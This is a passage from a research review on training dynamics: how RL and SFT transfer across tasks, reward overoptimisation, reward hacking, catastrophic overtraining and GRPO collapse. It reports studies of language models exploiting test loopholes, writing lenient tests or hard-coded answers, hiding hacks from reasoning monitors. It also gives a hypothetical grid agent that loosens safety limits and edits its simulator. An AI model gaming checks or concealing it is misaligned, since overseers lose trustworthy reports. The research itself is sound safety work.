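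The ten-point gain from RL may overstate how much reasoning carried over from mathematics. Three of the twelve tasks account for about eight of those points, if all tasks count equally. On one, MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 9% to 46%. Most of its questions have ten options, so the base model did no better than guessing. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored only 1%, and scores that low usually mean the grading program could not find an answer in the text. RL may have taught the model to finish its answers in a form the program could read, which is useful but much less than a new ability to reason.

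Ren and colleagues ran their own comparison of SFT and RL, with the same questions and number of updates for both. The model trained with SFT scored 55% on coding and 63% on science, compared with 44% and 51% for the one trained with RL. But SFT used a larger model's worked solutions, while RL used only the model's own attempts and a score. The two methods also used different amounts of computation.

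### Rewards for correct answers and for good conversation

RL on one subject can help with others even when the reward doesn't depend on whether answers are correct. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with RL on 5,000 prompts each. The study varied the prompts and the reward separately, and the reward came from either an automatic answer checker or a reward model trained on human preferences.

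| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 49.0% | 34.3% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved its conversation only about half as much as training on conversation did. The same imbalance appeared in a model twice the size, and a second AI judge ranked the conversational answers in the same order.

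Such broad gains from such different training suggest that RL brought out skills the base model already had. Consistent with this, 1,000 conversation prompts were enough to produce the full gain in coding, while conversation kept improving up to 5,000 prompts.

When a model was trained with RL on conversation and then on mathematics, the second stage lowered its conversation score from 61% to 52% and its science score from 49% to 42%. Its score on a second conversation test did not change. Training on a mix of mathematics and conversation prompts with one reward model avoided most of the conflict between the two subjects, and the resulting model scored 79% in mathematics and 54% in conversation.

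SFT on 5,000 examples gave much worse results. After SFT on mathematics, the model's science score fell from 43% to 10%, while its coding score rose from 58% to 62%. Guessing would score 25% on the four-option science questions, so a score of 10% suggests missing or unreadable answers. SFT on conversations lowered science from 43% to 31% and mathematics from 72% to 46%, but also improved coding. These runs made three passes over the 5,000 examples, so the model saw fewer examples in total than in a single pass of Ren and colleagues' experiment. Training may have stopped during a temporary dip, and nobody checked whether longer training would have restored the scores.

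### When other abilities suffer, and how quickly

The choice between SFT and RL does not alone determine whether narrow training does harm. Both methods improved performance on other subjects when the base model was capable and the training rewarded or demonstrated reasoning that the model could use on those subjects. Most of the serious losses came from SFT on short or poor answers, unvaried prompts, weak models or very aggressive training schedules. RL usually preserved other abilities, but it could undo part of an earlier stage of training, and in the OMEGA experiments it made a model worse at unconventional matrix problems.

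The fastest losses mostly involved how a model answers. Lin, Sang and colleagues found that accuracy under changed instructions typically rose briefly during SFT and then collapsed to near zero. A small shift in probability could produce such a drop, as on a two-option question, because the model's answer can change once "up" becomes slightly more probable than "1". The early dip in Ren and colleagues' runs was also fast, but it was temporary and came with a surge in answer length. Lasting losses across several subjects, as in the harshest schedule, accumulated over many passes. Fesser and colleagues measured an even slower decline, of five points, on unfamiliar molecular networks.

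RL can also completely change a model's behaviour, and may remove some of its abilities, even when the model stays close to the starting model in KL divergence. In an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, RL made one of two planted behaviour patterns take over, and the model stopped answering questions with the other label. If two patterns are equally likely and never give the same answer, dropping one produces a KL divergence from the starting model of only log 2, or about 0.7.

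The equations for that experiment also show how a smooth process can produce a late and fairly sudden loss. Let w be the weight of the pattern that training favours, and Δ its advantage in average reward. With two patterns, the weight grows at the rate

dw/dt = 2Δ[w(1 − w)]².

If w starts at one half, as in the experiment, growth is fastest at the beginning, so other behaviour gets worse straight away. If w starts at 1%, growth is very slow at first, and the favoured pattern takes about three and a half times as long to grow from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 90%. A tester would see almost no change for most of the run, then a rapid loss of any ability the favoured pattern lacks. Nobody has shown that ordinary models contain such cleanly separated patterns, but the calculation means that a long stretch of stable scores outside the training subject doesn't prove that further training is safe.

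## Optimising for a flawed reward: gradual and sudden losses

Training can make a model worse even on familiar inputs if the score it maximises doesn't quite match what the designers want. That score is called the proxy reward, and the outcome the designers want is the true reward. For a chatbot, the proxy reward might come from a reward model trained on human preferences, while the true reward is how helpful the answers are. Overoptimisation is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. It often involves reward hacking, in which a model earns a high proxy reward without doing what the designers intended.

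This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains how it applies to language models. Early in training, answers with a high proxy reward are usually good. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are a poor guide to quality. This can happen even when the prompts are familiar. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout, unlike in a run that breaks down numerically.

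### A slow rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the score of a reward model with 6 billion weights as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on this model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy.

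They compared RL with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n leaves the weights alone, but a larger n still means stronger optimisation. For both methods, the researchers measured how far the output had moved from the starting model by KL divergence, the measure of change in output probabilities introduced in the previous section. For best-of-n it is

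KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

An answer that outscores a fraction u of the model's answers becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to be the output. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of that factor over the chosen answers, which gives the formula in nats.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the true reward minus its starting value. Gao and colleagues found that

- R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n
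- R = d(a − b·log d) for RL.

The constant a reflects how quickly the true reward improves at first, and b reflects how quickly flaws in the proxy cancel that improvement. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The table shows best-of-n with illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers per prompt (n) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
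| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, and the gain is gone at d = a/b = 4. The reward declines very slowly as n grows. Increasing n from 147 answers per prompt to 22,000 loses only a quarter of the gain.

For RL, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. At twice the peak distance, 61% of the peak gain remains. Gao and colleagues observed that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of RL steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run twice as long as the one that reaches the peak would therefore lose about two fifths of the peak gain, which is a substantial but gradual loss.

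Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. A sudden collapse in that range would have contradicted the formula. However, the "true" reward was the score of a model with the same architecture as the proxies, so human judgements might not have declined so smoothly.

Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that score two points above average on the proxy would then be, on average, one point above average in true reward. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the average true reward, but only by half as much as the proxy score. The observed fall therefore requires another kind of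 error, such as a proxy that overrates certain unusual answers.

### How far to optimise

A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward depended on how far the model had moved, with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the true reward level off earlier, so it worked like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

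A proxy trained on better data can be optimised further. Gao and colleagues' proxies were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher true reward than one pass, but one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from a given amount of data:

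gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the largest KL divergence the designers allow, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit comes from choosing the best of n values drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which for large n is about σ√(2 log n) above the average. A budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly eᴷ answers, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). The data also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. The comparisons contain no information about the rest, so no method can use them to pick better answers from outside that group.

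The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means sampling roughly ten times as many answers per prompt. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The rule doesn't give an exact stopping point, because p is unknown in practice.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data. They treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion weights as the true reward and trained proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true reward on 128 new prompts. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this highest reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve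 based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. The exact form is therefore uncertain, but the returns from more data clearly diminish fast.

The formula gives an upper limit on the result, which levels off instead of falling once K exceeds what the data supports. A model that follows an actual proxy can do worse than this limit, as Gao and colleagues' curves show. The proof also assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers without training the model on the reward, so they don't show how an RL run would behave.

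### Sharp drops in simulated traffic and epidemics

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found much more sudden losses. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments and trained RL agents of different sizes on each. In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned less of the true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sharp.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward as agents grew |
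|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sharp fall |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Sharp fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Sharp fall |
| Epidemic policy | Gives too little weight to health | No fall |
| Epidemic policy | Ignores political cost | Sharp fall |
| Riverraid, a video game | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No fall |
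| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Insulin dosing | Counts health risk but not the cost of treatment | Fall without a sharp drop |

In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a highway from a side road. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small agents let their cars merge, which slightly slows the traffic behind them. Larger agents stop their cars before the merge, so the many cars already on the highway can keep moving fast.

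Suppose, for illustration, that there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the side road. If the car on the side road merges, all 20 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 28, and the average speed of all 20 rises to 26.6. Stopping therefore increases the proxy reward, even though the stopped car makes no progress.

A toy example, also with invented scores, shows why the true reward can drop so suddenly. It has three policies, which are rules the agent could use to choose actions.

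| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Creep forward and merge late | 70 | 60 |
| Merge smoothly | 80 | 80 |
| Block the side road | 81 | 20 |

An agent that can carry out only the first two policies does best by merging smoothly. If a slightly more capable agent can also block the road, blocking becomes its best policy under the proxy reward. This change raises the proxy reward by one point and lowers the true reward by 60.

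Most policies can rank similarly under the proxy and the true reward even when the best policy differs. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues studied, the two rewards were strongly positively correlated, but reward hacking still occurred.

The sharp drops appeared when Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agents' neural networks. They changed the width and depth, which altered the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. They trained a separate agent at each size, so a drop between two sizes shows that one finished agent behaves very differently from another, not that either suddenly got worse during training.

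They also varied three other kinds of capability, each in one environment:

- **Training steps.** In Riverraid, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but further training lowered the true reward. The flaw was too little weight on smooth movement, which had seemed harmless when only the agent's size varied.
- **Action precision.** In traffic, the researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen number. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.
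- **Quality of observations.** In the epidemic simulation, more random testing gave the agent better information. The proxy reward stayed similar while the true reward fell slightly.

The sharp drops are unlikely to be artefacts of the metric, because the agents' behaviour usually changed at the same point. In the epidemic simulation, for example, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept infections and the average level of restrictions low, but caused serious political damage because the public had seen few signs of an outbreak.

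### Why the true reward turns downwards

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues give a geometric explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They describe each policy by how often the agent takes each action in each situation, counting later steps less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. The proxy and the true reward each increase steadily in one direction across this solid.

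Training first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. The true reward keeps rising as long as the path makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the true reward's direction. A turn may increase the angle beyond 90 degrees, and the true reward then falls while the proxy continues to rise more slowly.

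Suppose the proxy increases fastest straight up and the true reward increases fastest at 45 degrees to the right of vertical. Each unit of upward movement raises the true reward by 0.71. The path then meets a face that slopes up to the left, 30 degrees above the horizontal. Each unit of movement along the face raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.26.

The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. If designers know that the two directions differ by at most an angle θ, the true reward cannot fall while the proxy's gain per unit of movement stays above sin θ times its original rate. In the example, θ is 45° and the original rate is 1, so the threshold is about 0.71. The proxy's rate drops to 0.5 at the face, so designers following the rule would stop training there. In practice, they may have no reliable way to know θ.

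On this account, the true reward starts to fall at a definite point but then declines steadily, without a jump. The toy example also has no jump if training gradually shifts the agent from merging to blocking, since the true reward then passes through every value between 80 and 20. The fall is nearly vertical when plotted against the proxy reward, because it all happens within one point of proxy reward, but it could be slow when plotted against training steps. A researcher who compares only finished agents sees just the two endpoints.

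### When more capability leads to catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that a very capable agent with a flawed objective will do extreme harm under certain conditions. The objective must depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about, and the designers must fix it in advance. The agent must know its environment and choose the policy with the highest expected reward under that objective.

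One example is a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

Marklund and colleagues compare an agent that skilfully pursues an unrelated goal with one that knows nothing, such as an untrained neural network. The untrained network is useless but mostly harmless. The skilled agent does far worse, because it can rearrange the world to suit its goal. They set a safety threshold between the two agents' levels of performance and call any result below it catastrophic.

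To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain a certain amount of information about the true reward:

information ≥ D/q.

Here q is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. The probability of "yes" is equal to the safety threshold in one, and close to the true reward that an unrelated goal would produce in the other.

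For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the unrelated goal gives 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If q is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to manage. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because describing a single outcome in detail might take terabytes and a safe plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how hard it is to reach any particular one.

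The most doubtful condition is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. People who dislike one kind of blackout also dislike similar ones, so a reward model can generalise from a few examples to many cases. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward and argue that the requirement would still be very large. However, they still assume that different groups are independent, and leave other forms of generalisation to future work. The theorem also requires the true reward to be unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about.

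They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, optimising even a proxy with very little information can produce better results than an uninformed agent would, if the optimisation is limited enough. This resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but the proof doesn't give the best stopping point or show whether the true reward falls gradually beyond it.

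The theorem leaves two practical cases open. Developers often stop training early and release a model with fixed weights, and such a model may not maximise any objective when deployed. Designers can also keep updating the objective as they see what the agent does.

### The onset of reward hacking in language models

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) followed reward hacking step by step through 325 RL runs. They trained two small Qwen3 models to solve programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one set-up, the prompt mentioned but didn't show a function that would test the solution, so the model could write its own lenient version. In the other, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the model could write code that returned only the expected answers. A solution that used the loophole earned the same reward as a correct one.

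The study defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers exploited the loophole. Exploits were usually rare at first and then spread rapidly. The timing of the onset was hard to predict from the starting model, since a model that exploited the loophole more often before training could reach the onset later than one that exploited it less. The timing also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed.

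The training method, GRPO, helps explain the rapid spread. As described earlier, it scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem. If one answer in a group of 16 earns the full reward and the other 15 earn the same lower reward, the successful answer gets a score of √15, or about 3.9. If half of the group succeeds, each success gets a score of only 1. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare exploit on a problem that the model can't solve.

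Larger groups also make it easier to find an exploit. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of containing one, an exploit will appear in 1.6% of groups of 16 and 6.2% of groups of 64. Deng and colleagues found that larger groups could make the onset earlier. Training on easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. They suggest this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the exploits.

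The spread was fast but probably didn't involve a sudden change of mechanism. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the chances of a correct answer, an exploit or another failure on each problem, and adjusts them a little after every step. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict runs of the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs with the same settings were off by 23.5% on average, because the timing of onset varied by chance between runs.

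As with the two competing behaviour patterns in the previous section, small, steady changes can make an exploit spread quickly. The simulator adjusts log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. If an exploit starts at 0.1% of answers and its log-odds rise by 0.1 at each step, it stays below 10% for the first 47 steps, then reaches 90% in the next 44.

Reward hacking can increase without any loss of ability. If the model exploits loopholes only on problems it couldn't solve anyway, it gives no fewer correct answers than before. Deng and colleagues compared accuracy between training orders using measurements from before the onset of reward hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance fell afterwards.

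The amount of training before the onset can also vary with the order of the training problems. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new orders. In real runs, these delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders, and slightly increased the share of correct solutions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general way to measure which training pressures make a behaviour more common, which could help explain such differences.

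Reward hacking learned on one task can carry over to another, which gives some support to premise 1. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports training models on a number game in which they could override the program that checked their answers, then testing them on ordinary programming problems from HumanEval. Qwen3-8B's rate of reward hacking on HumanEval was 3% after SFT and 17% after RL. The test covers only the base model and the end of each training stage, so it doesn't show whether the rise was gradual.

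Training stages before RL also matter. In *Countdown-Code*, reward hacking increased in all the models over SFT and RL combined, and the SFT examples came from a filtered synthetic dataset. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT, but doesn't extend this claim to other models.

A KL penalty may also hide reward hacking without preventing it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes consistent reward hacking across a range of open models and settings. With a KL penalty, the models still learned to exploit loopholes, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

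Google found a related effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, according to a passage from its October 2026 safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

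More capable models do not necessarily exploit rewards more. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The report compares finished models, so it doesn't show how often they cheated at different points in training.

### Why one study found a slope and the other a cliff

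Gao and colleagues found a gradual decline and Pan and colleagues found sharp drops partly because they measured different things. Gao and colleagues tracked the true reward as optimisation moved one model further from its starting point, whereas Pan and colleagues found the drops between separately trained agents of different sizes. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both. They found no sign of a sharp change with model size, but two sizes are too few to rule one out at other sizes.

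The rewards were also flawed in different ways. A reward model learned from thousands of comparisons probably has many small errors spread over different kinds of answers, whereas Pan and colleagues' hand-written rewards each had one large, systematic error, such as measuring speed instead of journey time. An agent that discovers such an error can exploit it repeatedly.

Whether the loss is gradual or sudden also depends on the number of available strategies. A car at a merge can do little besides join the traffic or stay out of it, so a change of strategy has a large effect. A language model can make its answers slightly longer or more flattering, and its reward is averaged over many prompts. Suppose each of 100 prompts has its own exploit, and using it loses all the true reward on that prompt. If the model discovers one exploit every ten steps, the average true reward falls steadily over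 1,000 steps, even though each loss is sudden. If one exploit works on every prompt, the whole loss can happen at once.

Deng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Like Gao and colleagues, they used language models, but their reward came from a program with a loophole that worked on many problems, and the exploits spread quickly. This suggests that the type of flaw matters more than the type of model. However, Deng and colleagues measured the share of exploits, not the true reward, and none of these studies varied one factor at a time. A better test would train copies of one language model with the same RL method, some on a learned reward and others on a hand-written reward with a single loophole, and measure the true reward at every step.

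## When longer training makes a model fragile or breaks the run

Longer training can harm a model even when the score it improves is a good measure of what the designers want. A model with more pretraining may lose more of its abilities when developers later fine-tune it. An RL run may break down partway through, leaving a model that gives useless answers even on the training task. The fragility builds gradually, but a breakdown can happen within a few dozen steps.

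### Catastrophic overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They took versions saved at different points in its pretraining and gave each one instruction tuning (SFT on example requests and responses), using the learning rate that worked best for that version.

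Before instruction tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and was up to 3% worse at following instructions, which the tuning was meant to improve. Its benchmark scores were about the same as those of a version trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens, so half of the pretraining brought no benefit on these tests. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the loss is small.

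The effect depends on the fine-tuning task and the model. When the group fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its scores on that task, although the model lost more ability on some text benchmarks. A 7-billion-weight model from the same family showed no overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens.

Larger models may still decline if they are trained for longer. Three trillion tokens is about 3,000 per weight for the smaller model but only about 430 for the larger one. The smaller model began to decline at around 2.5 trillion tokens. If the decline depends on the ratio of tokens to weights, which is only a guess, the larger model would begin to decline at around 17.5 trillion. That is not far beyond the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama-3-8B.

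### Why the curve is U-shaped

The saved versions of OLMo-1B also differed in their learning rate, which fell during pretraining. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of their own on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise to the finished weights:

θ̃ = θ + ε, where ε ~ N(0, γ²Σ).

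Here θ stands for the original weights, Σ describes how widely the weights varied before training, and γ sets the amount of noise. The group measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better.

The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, a pattern the group calls progressive sensitivity. Perplexity after the noise is the original perplexity, which falls with more pretraining, plus the damage, which rises. At first the model improves faster than the damage grows, and later the damage grows faster, so perplexity after the noise follows a U-shaped curve. The curve has no cliff because the two rates are equal at its lowest point, where a little more pretraining makes almost no difference. With stronger noise, the lowest point comes earlier in pretraining.

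The group's mathematical model shows where the turning point comes from. A simple linear network learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. A feature of strength σ adds σ² to the loss until the network learns it. Once the network has learned it, noise in the corresponding weights adds at least 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of inputs. Learning the feature therefore changes the loss after noise by at least

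(2dγ² − σ)σ.

If 2dγ² is 0.3 and the change is exactly this large, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.7, learning one of strength 0.5 lowers it by 0.1, and learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.02. In this example, pretraining starts to do harm when only features weaker than 0.3 remain. Each of these can raise the loss by at most 0.0225, so it would take many of them to undo the early gains.

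### The cost of smaller updates

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same U-shaped curve as noise. Smaller updates do less damage, but they may also leave the model worse at the new task. The outcome depends on how the best learning rate for the new task changes as pretraining gets longer:

- If it stays constant, the model eventually gets worse at both the new task and its general abilities.
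- If it falls slowly, the new task may improve while general abilities decline.
- If it falls quickly, both can keep improving.

Springer and colleagues found that choosing the best learning rate for the new task didn't always prevent the damage. With enough pretraining, the small models still got worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, on code and on two of the classification tasks. On two classification tasks, they also got worse at the new task.

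Changing the training data more gradually can also limit the damage. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports fine-tuning OLMo-1B with a loss that shifted slowly from pretraining to instruction tuning. The model still performed well on the new task and suffered less from overtraining. Mixing a constant share of pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data also helped. The damage therefore depends partly on how developers fine-tune the model, as well as on how long they pretrained it.

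### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the growing sensitivity comes from how developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. They explain it in terms of sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss surface curves around the current weights.

Consider a single weight x with the loss ½sx², where s is the sharpness. The slope of the loss is sx, so one training step with learning rate η changes x to

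(1 − ηs)x.

The weight moves closer to the minimum at zero only if the sharpness s is less than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above that limit, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away. A learning rate of 0.1 is stable up to a sharpness of 20, and a rate of 0.01 is stable up to 200. In simpler neural networks, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit, so the model can settle in a sharper region, where later fine-tuning disturbs it more.

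Language models train with more complicated methods and may not follow this rule exactly, so Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. The most informative cases were SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), whose developers kept the learning rate constant for much of pretraining and then lowered it. Sharpness stayed level while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall.

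In SmolLM3, the loss of general abilities after fine-tuning also jumped at that point. Such a jump coincides with a change in the training schedule, but on a plot against the number of tokens it could look like a threshold in pretraining length.

Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning-rate decay, not the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, though they acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove causation. However, the small models that Springer's group trained all finished with a learning rate of zero, and those with more pretraining were still more sensitive. The longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, which might reconcile the two results.

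There is little evidence from larger models. The Apertus measurements show that sharpness rose in a model with 8 billion weights, but not that longer pretraining made the model worse after fine-tuning. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested a related kind of fragility by disturbing models slightly during fine-tuning. Longer pretraining could make OLMo less stable during fine-tuning on mathematics, but it made small vision models more stable.

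Rofin and colleagues recommend that developers use the lowest fine-tuning learning rate that still gives good results on the new task. In four models with a billion weights each, lower rates preserved more general ability at the same training loss. This fits the SFT experiments described earlier, in which the highest constant rate did the most damage. The group also suggests a higher learning rate in pretraining or a shorter decay period. However, they compared models by loss on the fine-tuning examples, so the results don't show how a lower rate affects performance on new requests.

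### How training collapses in search agents

RL can fail much faster. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer factual questions using a search engine. They used GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same question. In the run they analysed most closely, training went through three phases.

| Training steps | Probability of correct answers | Reward | Size of updates |
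|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 60 | Almost constant | Rising | Stable |
| About 60 to 120 | Slowly falling | Still rising | Stable |
| After about 120 | Falling sharply | Starts to fall, then collapses | Growing explosively |

The second column is the probability the model gives to particular correct answers, including the searches that lead to them. This probability can fall while the reward rises, because a model can be right more often while spreading its probability over many wordings.

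The problem starts because wrong answers often contain correct steps. By training step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer. GRPO gives every step in an answer the same score, so it penalises these good searches along with the later mistakes.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. Each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If one correct answer and all six wrong ones open with the same search, the scores for that search add up to −1.73, and training makes a useful search less likely. This is an extreme case, but the harm can also spread between searches that are similar but not identical, because the model represents them in similar ways.

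Low probabilities then make the problem worse. For a token with probability p and score A, an update changes the token's logit (the number from which the model computes its probability) by an amount proportional to

A(1 − p).

A penalty has a weight of 0.01 on a token with probability 0.99 and a weight of 0.99 on a token with probability 0.01. Penalties therefore have more weight as the model becomes less confident, and they lower its confidence further.

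GRPO also multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. It caps large ratios for rewarded tokens but not for penalised ones, so a few penalised tokens can cause very large updates. Eventually the model produced random, nonsensical text.

All four models the group tested, with 3 billion or 7 billion weights, collapsed within 300 steps. To prevent this, Deng, Li and colleagues added a penalty that applies when an update lowers the probability of a search or answer that training should preserve. Without the penalty, one model collapsed at around step 200. A weak penalty delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a stronger one prevented it for all 500 steps shown. These results support their explanation, but a penalty that limits changes to the model might also steady training for other reasons.

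When the run stayed stable, RL on a narrow task also improved performance on other question sets. With the penalty, the 7-billion-weight base model averaged 48% across seven question sets, compared with 35% for the best version from ordinary GRPO before its collapse. It improved on all five sets that were not part of its training, so the harm in this case came from the breakdown rather than from the narrow task.

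### When answers lose their variety

In the search agents, entropy rose sharply before the collapse as the model spread its probability too widely. Verma saw the opposite failure, a loss of variety called entropy collapse, in another search agent. A sudden rise or fall in entropy can therefore be a warning sign.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out when a reward reduces variety. Let pₖ be the probability of token k and H the entropy over all possible next tokens. If training raises the token's logit by a small amount ε, entropy changes by about

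ΔH = −ε·pₖ(H + log pₖ).

Rewarding a token lowers the entropy H if the token's probability pₖ is greater than e^(−H), and raises it if pₖ is smaller. Suppose that three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.80 and e^(−H) is 0.45, so rewarding the first token reduces variety, while rewarding either of the others increases it. Penalising a token has the opposite effect.

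A full GRPO update changes all the logits at once, so the dividing line is slightly different, but the conclusion is similar. If a token's reward had nothing to do with its probability, the changes in entropy would cancel out on average. Entropy collapses when training keeps rewarding answers that the model already considers likely. To counter this, Wang, Xie and colleagues ignore updates from the tokens with the most extreme effects on entropy, which kept entropy more stable in their experiments.

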